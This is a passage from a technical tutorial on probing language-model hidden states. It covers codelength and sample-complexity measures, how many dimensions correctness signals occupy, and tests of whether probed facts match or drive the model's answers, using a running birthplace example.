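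The masks that define a subnetwork change the computation that produces the hidden states. A good score on birthplaces would therefore show that part of the network can classify them, but not that the country is accessible in layer A's original hidden states, which is what a probe on layer A tests.

### Training data on the horizontal axis

Whitney and colleagues plot a probe's loss on new data against the number of training examples. Test loss is the curve's height at a given number of examples, and the online codelength is the area under the curve.

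They use an invented task to show how the ranking of two representations can change along the curve. Each input is a string of *d* random bits, and the label is whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd or even. One representation is a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong, and the other is the original string. A probe on the copy does well immediately but can never improve. A learner given the original strings can treat each string and its label as a linear equation, work out the hidden positions after *d* linearly independent examples, and then make no mistakes.

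Suppose *d* is 100 and the copy is wrong 10% of the time. The string overtakes the copy in accuracy after about 100 examples. The string's total codelength is 100 bits, while the copy takes 0.47 bits per label, so the string has the shorter code only after about 213 examples. Codelength reflects the change later because it includes all the earlier losses.

The same thing happened with images of handwritten digits. With 60 labels, a compressed code of eight numbers had a lower loss than the raw pixels (0.70 nats against 1.54). With 31,936 labels, the code had a higher loss (0.13 nats against 0.10), but its codelength was still slightly shorter (4,898 nats against 5,002).

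To avoid this dependence on the size of the data set, Whitney and colleagues choose a target loss ε and measure what it takes to reach it. If L(*i*) is again the average loss on a new person after training on *i* people, the surplus description length is

SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(*i*) − ε), summed over *i* = 1, 2, 3, …

This is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the target. The sample complexity is the number of examples at which the curve reaches that line:

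SC(ε) = the smallest *n* for which L(*n*) ≤ ε

Once the loss curve falls below the target and stays there, more data changes neither measure. If the curve has not reached the target, both measures give only lower bounds. With a target of 0.1 nats, 461 labels were too few for any ELMo layer to reach it, so neither measure would have supported choosing layer 0, even though it had the shortest code at that size. With 474,838 labels, layers 1 and 2 had similar losses of 0.08 and 0.09 nats, but surpluses of 2,765 and 7,070 nats. Layer 0 still had not reached the target.

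### Surplus and sample complexity in the running example

The probes trained for the online code already provide the learning curves. After 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 people, the loss is 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 bits at layer A, and 1.6, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.5 at layer B. With no training data, it is 2 bits at both. Each block uses the loss of the probe trained before it, so at a target of 0.6 bits the surpluses are

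A: (1,000 × 1.4) + (1,000 × 0.2) = 1,600 bits

B: (1,000 × 1.4) + (1,000 × 1.0) + (2,000 × 0.5) = 3,400 bits

Layer A reaches the target after 2,000 people and layer B after 4,000. The table gives the results for other targets, with layer A first.

| Target loss (bits) | Surplus (bits) | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 600, 800 | 1,000, 2,000 |
| 1.0 | 1,000, 1,800 | 1,000, 4,000 |
| 0.6 | 1,600, 3,400 | 2,000, 4,000 |
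| 0.5 | 2,000, 4,200 | 4,000, 8,000 |
| 0.4 | over 2,800, over 5,000 | over 8,000, over 8,000 |

At a target of 0.5 bits, the surplus equals the extra bits the online code needs while the probe is learning, because 0.5 bits is also the final loss. A lower target gives only lower bounds. Whitney and colleagues suggest setting the target to the loss of a large model trained on the raw data. For birthplaces, the raw data are the names, so the target would be about 1.4 bits, the loss of the name baseline. That target tests how soon a probe on the hidden state matches the name baseline, but studying the stored fact requires a lower target.

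Sample complexity is easier to explain than surplus but less stable. If layer B's loss after 4,000 people were 0.61 bits instead of 0.60, its sample complexity at a target of 0.6 would jump to 8,000, the next size measured, while its surplus would rise by only 40 bits.

But like the codelength, the surplus depends on how the data is divided into blocks. Assigning the first 1,000 people the loss of an untrained probe overstates the area, because the loss falls as the probe trains. Using the loss at the end of each block instead gives surpluses of 200 bits for A and 1,500 for B. The true values at a target of 0.6 therefore lie between 200 and 1,600 bits for A and between 1,500 and 3,400 for B.

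### How many dimensions carry correctness?

The best probe capacity depends on the amount of training data, so claims about how many dimensions a signal occupies are harder to interpret. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained correctness probes on 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, using right and wrong answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, many of which invite common misconceptions. They reduced the hidden states to between 1 and 32 dimensions with partial least squares, which picks the directions most closely related to the labels.

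In every model, the AUROC peaked at two to eight dimensions and then fell. For GPT-2, it fell from 0.758 with three dimensions to 0.621 with 32, but for Qwen2.5-14B it fell by only about 1%. Cho and colleagues concluded that the signal occupies two to eight dimensions, arguing that if it were more spread out, extra dimensions would not lower the AUROC.

That argument is weak when labels are limited, because each extra dimension also gives the probe more noise to fit. Their own probes on the full hidden states, trained with a penalty on large weights, scored 0.80 to 0.84 on the three GPT-2 models, higher than the peaks of 0.76 to 0.79. A linear probe with two possible answers also always ends up using a single direction. The number of dimensions only limits where training can look for that direction, so the peak partly measures how much capacity the data can support.

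A second experiment is better evidence for a small number of dimensions. In five models, Cho and colleagues searched for directions along which swapping values between right and wrong answers would flip the predicted correctness. The best results came with one to five dimensions, although Llama 3.2 3B scored almost as well with 32 (0.935, against a best of 0.944).

Lee and colleagues had more data, about 4,000 to 20,000 examples per data set, and found small gains from adding further dimensions. AUROC was 0.910 with two dimensions, 0.941 with five and 0.952 with the full hidden state. A few dimensions therefore capture most, but not all, of the signal in data sets like these.

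Rare entities may need more, as Bhandari and colleagues found for PopQA's obscure subjects. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, compared a single direction with a full linear probe for telling true sentences from false ones in Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Facts | Single direction | Full linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
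| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Vicidomini attributes the slightly wider gap on CounterFact to the model's lack of knowledge, because it could complete only 32% of a sample of the facts. A difference of 0.011 is too small to support that, especially with only 45 pairs in the first group. The gap for mixed data is much larger, which suggests that the model uses different directions for different kinds of statement. Cho and colleagues likewise found that the directions for TruthfulQA and another data set, HaluEval, were almost perpendicular.

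The count also depends on which token's hidden state is read. Vicidomini used the full stop after each sentence. Without the full stop, the last token belonged to the word that made the sentence true or false, and the average gap across six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016. A single direction was then nearly enough, but partly because it could identify the word itself.

These results concern judgements of correctness, not attribute values such as birthplaces, so they don't establish how many dimensions birthplaces take up. They are still a good reason to plot separate curves for famous and obscure people, because a small probe chosen using the famous people may miss what the model encodes about the obscure ones.

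### Drawing and reading the curves

The data curve should usually be plotted first, because computing the online code already involves training most of the probes it needs. The researcher then only has to measure each probe's loss on the same test people. Whitney and colleagues used 10 to 20 training sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and repeated each with four to eight random subsets and starting weights.

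The vertical axis should show the score for guessing. Cho and colleagues report that 25 labels gave an AUROC of 0.69 on GPT-2, which is 90% of the full-data AUROC. But guessing gives 0.5, so those labels provided only about 70% of the full data's improvement over guessing.

To decide when to stop adding training data, a researcher can double it and see whether the score changes. *Inside-Out* (2025) did this for a correctness probe, which performed almost as well with 1,000 questions as with 2,000. In the running example, layer A passes this test because its loss is 0.5 bits at both 4,000 and 8,000 people. Layer B's loss falls by 0.1 bits over the same doubling, so in a real experiment the researcher should collect more labels before treating 0.5 bits as final. Even a flat curve can fall with more data, as the task with hidden positions shows.

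When the attribute has only four values, accuracy on shuffled labels is a better axis for the capacity curve than rank, and linear and MLP probes can share it. The sweep can stop once a probe fits nearly all the shuffled labels, because larger probes would have almost the same value on this axis. The researcher should use the people in the validation set to choose the probes on the frontier, then plot those probes' scores on the people in the test set. Choosing the best of 50 probes by their test scores would make the curve too high.

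The next table shows such a sweep for the running example, using all 8,000 people in the training set. It includes the three probes used earlier and a linear probe with a stronger penalty. We assume that each probe fits shuffled labels equally well at both layers.

| Probe | Accuracy on shuffled labels | V-information at A (bits) | V-information at B (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, strong penalty | 28% | 1.20 | 0.60 |
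| Linear | 32% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Smaller MLP | 60% | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| Larger MLP | 90% | 1.55 | 1.80 |

These curves cross. The most restricted probe is more accurate at layer A and the MLP probes are more accurate at layer B, so neither layer makes birthplaces more accessible in general. The checks for a gap between linear and MLP probes still apply, because the MLP probes may be computing part of the answer themselves at layer B.

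When two layers' data curves cross, the better layer depends on how many labels are available. The curve that falls faster at first may belong to a layer where a surname cue is easy to read. Researchers can check this by plotting the name baseline on the same graph. Curves for different probe types can also cross, as they did for the three-dimensional and full linear probes that Lee and colleagues tested. A crossing is convincing only if both ends of the curve come from the same data set, which was not true of the crossing Kavuri and colleagues found between linear and MLP probes.

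When the curves cross, the area under the frontier is also an unreliable summary. Suppose the researcher draws the frontier as a step function, zero until the first probe and then level until a better one appears, and divides the area under it by the width of the range to get an average height. Layer A has the higher average from 25% to 60% on the shuffled-label axis (1.34 bits, against 1.27 for layer B), but layer B has the higher average from 25% to 100% (1.51 bits, against 1.43 for A). A logarithmic axis would change the averages again, because it gives more weight to the simplest probes.

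## Checking decoded facts against what the model can answer

The curves for layers A and B show what a probe can learn from the hidden states, but like every measure so far, they don't include the model's own answers. A probe may read a person's correct country of birth from layer A even though the model gives the wrong one when asked. Even when the model answers correctly, it may not have used the information the probe reads. So the researcher also has to question the model, and then change the hidden state to see whether the answers change.

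### Invented biographies

The best-controlled comparison comes from *Physics of Language Models*. Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people with unique names and gave each a birth date, one of 200 birth cities, one of 300 universities, one of 100 majors and one of 263 employers. They drew these at random, independently of the name and of each other. Only the city where a person worked depended on another attribute, the employer. A baseline that sees only the name could therefore do no better than guess, so a probe that succeeds on people it wasn't trained on must be using what the model memorised in its own training.

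They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on six-sentence biographies of everyone. In the basic version, each person had one biography, with the attributes always in the same order and the name only at the start. In an augmented version, each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences. Training continued until the models predicted the attributes in these texts with well over 99% accuracy.

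They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people, such as which company a person worked for, and asked the same questions about the other half. Accuracy averaged 9.7% with one biography per person and 96.6% with five. More than half of the 9.7% came from birth dates, which always directly followed the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li used two kinds of probe to explain the difference, again training on half the people and testing on the other half. P-probing (for position) reads the last layer's hidden state at six points in a biography, each just before one of the attributes. In the basic model, the employer probe was about 2% accurate, close to guessing, until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In the augmented model, the probe was nearly 100% accurate at the first point, before the text had stated any attribute. So the basic model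 had memorised the employers but could retrieve them only after reading the text that came before them in the biography.

Q-probing (the Q stands for query) is closer to the probe in the running example. The model processes only a full name between a start token and an end token, and the probe reads the last layer's hidden state at the end token. Across the different versions of the training data, the probe's accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on the questions.

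Neither probe is strictly linear, because each also trains a low-rank update to the input embeddings, which then pass through 12 frozen layers. This lets the probe compute nonlinear functions of the name. For P-probing, the update has rank 2 and 102,048 parameters, about half as many as the 201,984 weights of a linear classifier for 263 employers. For Q-probing, it has rank 16 and 816,384 parameters, about four times as many as the classifier.

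The update cannot learn the answers by itself, because the names contain no clues to them and the test uses people the update was not trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried ranks of 4 and 64 and concluded that the smaller updates were sufficient.

The probe's embedding update may work like a prompt, changing the input so that the frozen layers retrieve an employer they would not have retrieved from the unmodified name. High accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a linear probe on the original hidden states, but the low accuracy on the basic model is stronger evidence, because the probe failed even with the update. The questions are also not a fully independent check, because fine-tuning trained an even larger embedding update, of rank 128, along with changes to the attention weights. The fine-tuned model is therefore also a trained readout that starts from the name.

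Training a model on biographies of some people can make facts about other people more accessible. Allen-Zhu and Li added five biographies each for another 100,000 people to the training data and fine-tuned the model only on questions about those people. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although each still had the same single shuffled biography. The number of times a corpus mentions someone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can answer questions about them.

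### Hidden knowledge

In a pretrained model, nobody controls what the names reveal, and a probe may seem to find facts that the model cannot state. *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues, gives this possibility a precise definition. For one question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and count how often a scoring method prefers the correct answer:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

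An external score uses only a model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use the model's hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a significantly higher average K than every external score.

One test question is which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were correct, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking answers by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would generate them put the correct answer higher in three of the eight pairs, or two after adjusting for answer length. Ranking them by the probability that the model would call each answer correct when asked got five pairs right. A linear probe on the hidden state for the question and answer ranked all eight correctly.

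The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the reference answer if it was missing. The probe beat the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation, by 40% on average. The average margin was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

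Gekhman and colleagues took several steps to keep the probe from learning the facts itself. They chose relations with many possible answers, which are hard to guess, and removed training questions that appeared in the test set. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse.

They trained the probe only on questions the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to recognise questions familiar to the model, which would not help it rank several answers to one question.

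These steps make it unlikely that the probe memorised test facts, but it could have learned to recognise the typical wording of correct answers. The correct answers in its training data had to match the reference wording exactly. The wrong ones came from sampling at a high temperature, which makes unusual wording more common. The reference answers added to the test set also had the standard wording. A classifier trained only on the text of the questions and answers would show how much of the gap could come from wording.

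Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that wording did matter in a different task, writing the conclusion of a logical argument. A baseline with ten visible features, such as the answer's length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes on hidden states.

In a case closer to attribute probing, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025, *Revealing economic facts*) found that linear regressions on hidden states estimated statistics such as a county's unemployment rate or a firm's total assets more accurately than the models' text answers did. But a regression fitted to labelled counties also learns the usual range of values and any pattern in the names, so it should be compared with a baseline fitted to the same labels.

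### Knowledge probes and prediction probes

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained two linear probes on the same hidden state, taken just before the model chose an option. The knowledge probe predicted the correct option, and the prediction probe predicted the option the model would choose. The table gives the model's percentage accuracy, then how many percentage points higher the knowledge probe's accuracy was.

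| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, science and technology | 65.2, +0.2 | 54.7, +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 90.9, 0.0 | 85.0, +0.2 |
| PubMedQA, medical research | 72.3, −0.3 | 75.7, 0.0 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic | 47.8, +2.5 | 32.6, +4.1 |
| TruthfulQA, misconceptions | 58.8, +21.3 | 56.7, +19.6 |
| BBQ, age stereotypes | 83.2, +9.3 | 59.9, +29.3 |

On questions of ordinary knowledge, the probe found almost no knowledge that the model wasn't already using. Park and colleagues interpret the large gaps on the last two benchmarks as knowledge that the models fail to act on. However, the probe also had labels from the same benchmark, and could have learned from them which kinds of option tend to be right. On BBQ, "undetermined" is the correct answer to about half the questions. Llama chose it in 13% to 27% of cases and the knowledge probe in 38% to 51%.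 The probe could have learned to choose it more often without extracting any more information about a particular question. On TruthfulQA, it could have learned to avoid popular answers.

Park and colleagues then adjusted the hidden states just enough to make the prediction probe's scores match the knowledge probe's. This improved the models' accuracy, so their choices respond to the directions that the prediction probe uses. But the correction includes whatever the knowledge probe learned from the labels, so the improvement does not prove that the models already had the right answers.

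### Reading the output properly

The size of a gap also depends on how well the researcher reads the model's output. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers over 50 questions, and scored new answers by their position along the resulting direction. In five models, this scoring was up to 32 points more accurate than the models' own probabilities on factual benchmarks, and 38 to 52 points more accurate on TruthfulQA.

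These gains are over a baseline that scores each answer by the probability of its wording after the question. This score can penalise long or unusual phrases, and the prompt never lists the options together, so the baseline may understate what can be learned from the model's output. The direction also had an advantage because it was fitted to labelled questions from the same kind of task. A direction fitted to ARC-Challenge did not transfer to TruthfulQA, so part of the gain on TruthfulQA may come from using its labels to learn about that benchmark's wrong answers.

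When Park and colleagues showed their models all the options, the knowledge probe gained at most 0.2 points on ARC-Challenge, which Armstrong and colleagues also used. The studies differ in other ways, but the contrast between their results suggests that a large gain over one scoring method is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. Format doesn't explain all of the probe's gains, since it still gained about 20 points on TruthfulQA.

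Even a better question format may not reveal what a model can answer. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures left out of its training. Comparing the probe only with the model's answers would overstate how much knowledge the outputs hide, because the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" already had an AUROC of 0.887. This difference was always positive, so the model always said "yes", but it tended to be larger when the conclusion followed. Moving the cut-off from zero to a fitted value raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was only 0.010 and 0.008 higher than that of the output scores.

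A bias towards particular answers could explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, but a misplaced cut-off cannot, because K depends only on how a score ranks the answers to one question. Such a bias is easy to correct for birthplaces. Suppose the model gives someone born in Norway a probability of 0.60 for Sweden and 0.30 for Norway, but its average probabilities over the training people are 0.50 for Sweden and 0.15 for Norway. The countries are equally common, so the researcher can divide by these averages, which gives 1.2 for Sweden and 2.0 for Norway and puts Norway first. A probe should have to beat this corrected output, which is estimated from the same training people with far fewer adjustable numbers.

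Other comparisons of correctness probes with strong baselines also show small gains. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding hidden states to information from the output raised AUROC by 0.0016 to 0.0596 in two models and two tasks. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), adding hidden states to prompt features improved performance by about 3 percentage points or less, which was within the variation between test folds. As Ashuach and colleagues found, another model's hidden states often predict correctness as well as the model's own.

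Some reported gaps compare numbers on different scales. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 2, a model family with public training data. For rare facts, it reports 84% separability in the hidden states but only 54% accuracy in the answers. A probe that scores 84% at separating right answers from wrong ones does not name the right answer to 84% of questions, so the 30-point difference does not measure how much hidden knowledge the model has.

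When a model's training data is public, researchers can run a useful control by testing the probes on facts the model cannot have seen. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the probes scored 80 to 83 on material from the training data and 61 to 64 on later events. But Ye and colleagues had removed every question about later events that any of their models answered correctly, so the two sets differ in difficulty as well as in whether the model had seen the material.

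### Removing what the probe reads

None of these comparisons shows whether the model uses the information that the probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing the information and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. If a linear probe reads a property along a direction *w*, the researcher can remove that direction from a hidden state *h* with

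*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h* / *w*·*w*) *w*

The probe's weighted sum *w*·*h*′ is then zero for every input. A new probe may still decode the property from another direction, so the procedure repeats until no linear probe predicts the property more accurately than always guessing the most common label. The model then continues its computation from the altered states.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT's last layer, whose hidden states have 768 numbers. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, which was easy because the words were visible in the input. The table gives the probe's accuracy and BERT's accuracy after the removal, in percent. As a control, the last column gives BERT's accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

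| Property | Directions removed | Probe | Words, after removal | Words, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Beginnings of phrases | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The last row is the clearest evidence that a model does not necessarily use information that a probe can decode. The probe identified the beginnings of phrases with far better accuracy than the 59% expected from always guessing the most common label, yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removing the property was only 0.085, though six properties are too few for a reliable estimate.

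For parts of speech, removal did much more damage than the random control, so BERT seems to rely on those directions. The result is much weaker for grammatical relations, where removal took out 738 of the hidden state's 768 dimensions and the random control did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the labels back to BERT and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the removal had destroyed other information too.

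In the running example, each round would remove only the three directions that a linear probe for four countries needs. The researcher would remove them from layer A at the name's last token, let the later layers run, and ask where the person was born. Suppose the model's accuracy fell from 70% to 40%, but only to 69% when random directions were removed instead. The answers would then depend on something encoded in those directions, but that might be the person's native language, which is closely related to the country. Asking about the same people's professions would show whether the removal also damaged the model's recall of other facts.

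If accuracy did not fall, the model might still use the birthplace. Earlier layers could have copied the country to another token, or the model could hold it in a form that only an MLP probe can read. Later layers could also retrieve the country again, because the altered state may still identify the person.

Replacement is a more specific test than removal. The researcher takes the model's hidden state for a Swede, replaces its values along the probe's directions with those typical of hidden states for Norwegians, and checks whether the model now answers "Norway". Many kinds of damage can make an answer wrong, but few would change it to the predicted country. Lei and Cooper's experiment with the spiral of chemical elements used this kind of prediction.

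### What agreement and disagreement justify

The linear probe in the running example names the right country for 1,700 of the 2,000 test people. Suppose the model itself answers correctly for 1,400 of them, as follows:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe right** | 1,320 | 380 |
| **Probe wrong** | 80 | 220 |

For the 1,320 people on whom the probe and the model are both right, the researcher can say that the probe decodes the country from the hidden state and that the model can output it. Testing whether the model's answer depends on the information the probe decodes requires removing or replacing that information in the hidden state. Both may also be using surnames, which only the invented biographies rule out by design. Some of the overlap is expected by chance, because two independent predictors with these accuracies would both be right for about 1,190 people.

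The 380 people on whom only the probe is right are candidates for hidden knowledge, but some of them must be excluded. Suppose the name baseline is right for 230 of them and the corrected output probabilities for another 90, leaving 60. If the probe guesses at random whenever it cannot read the country, its 300 errors imply about 100 lucky guesses, which could account for all 60. A claim of hidden knowledge should rest on the people who remain, and only if there are more of them than luck would produce. Excluding everyone whose country can be guessed from their name is strict, since the model may have stored their birthplaces as well.

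For the 80 people whose country only the model gets right, the probe missed information the model has, unless the model guessed. The model may retrieve the country only after reading the question, or from a layer or token that wasn't probed. These cases are a reason to probe other layers and tokens, and they illustrate why a failed probe doesn't show that a model lacks a fact.

Even failure on both tests, as with the 220 people, does not justify that claim. Allen-Zhu and Li's basic model failed both tests for nearly every employer, yet it could complete the same people's biographies almost perfectly.
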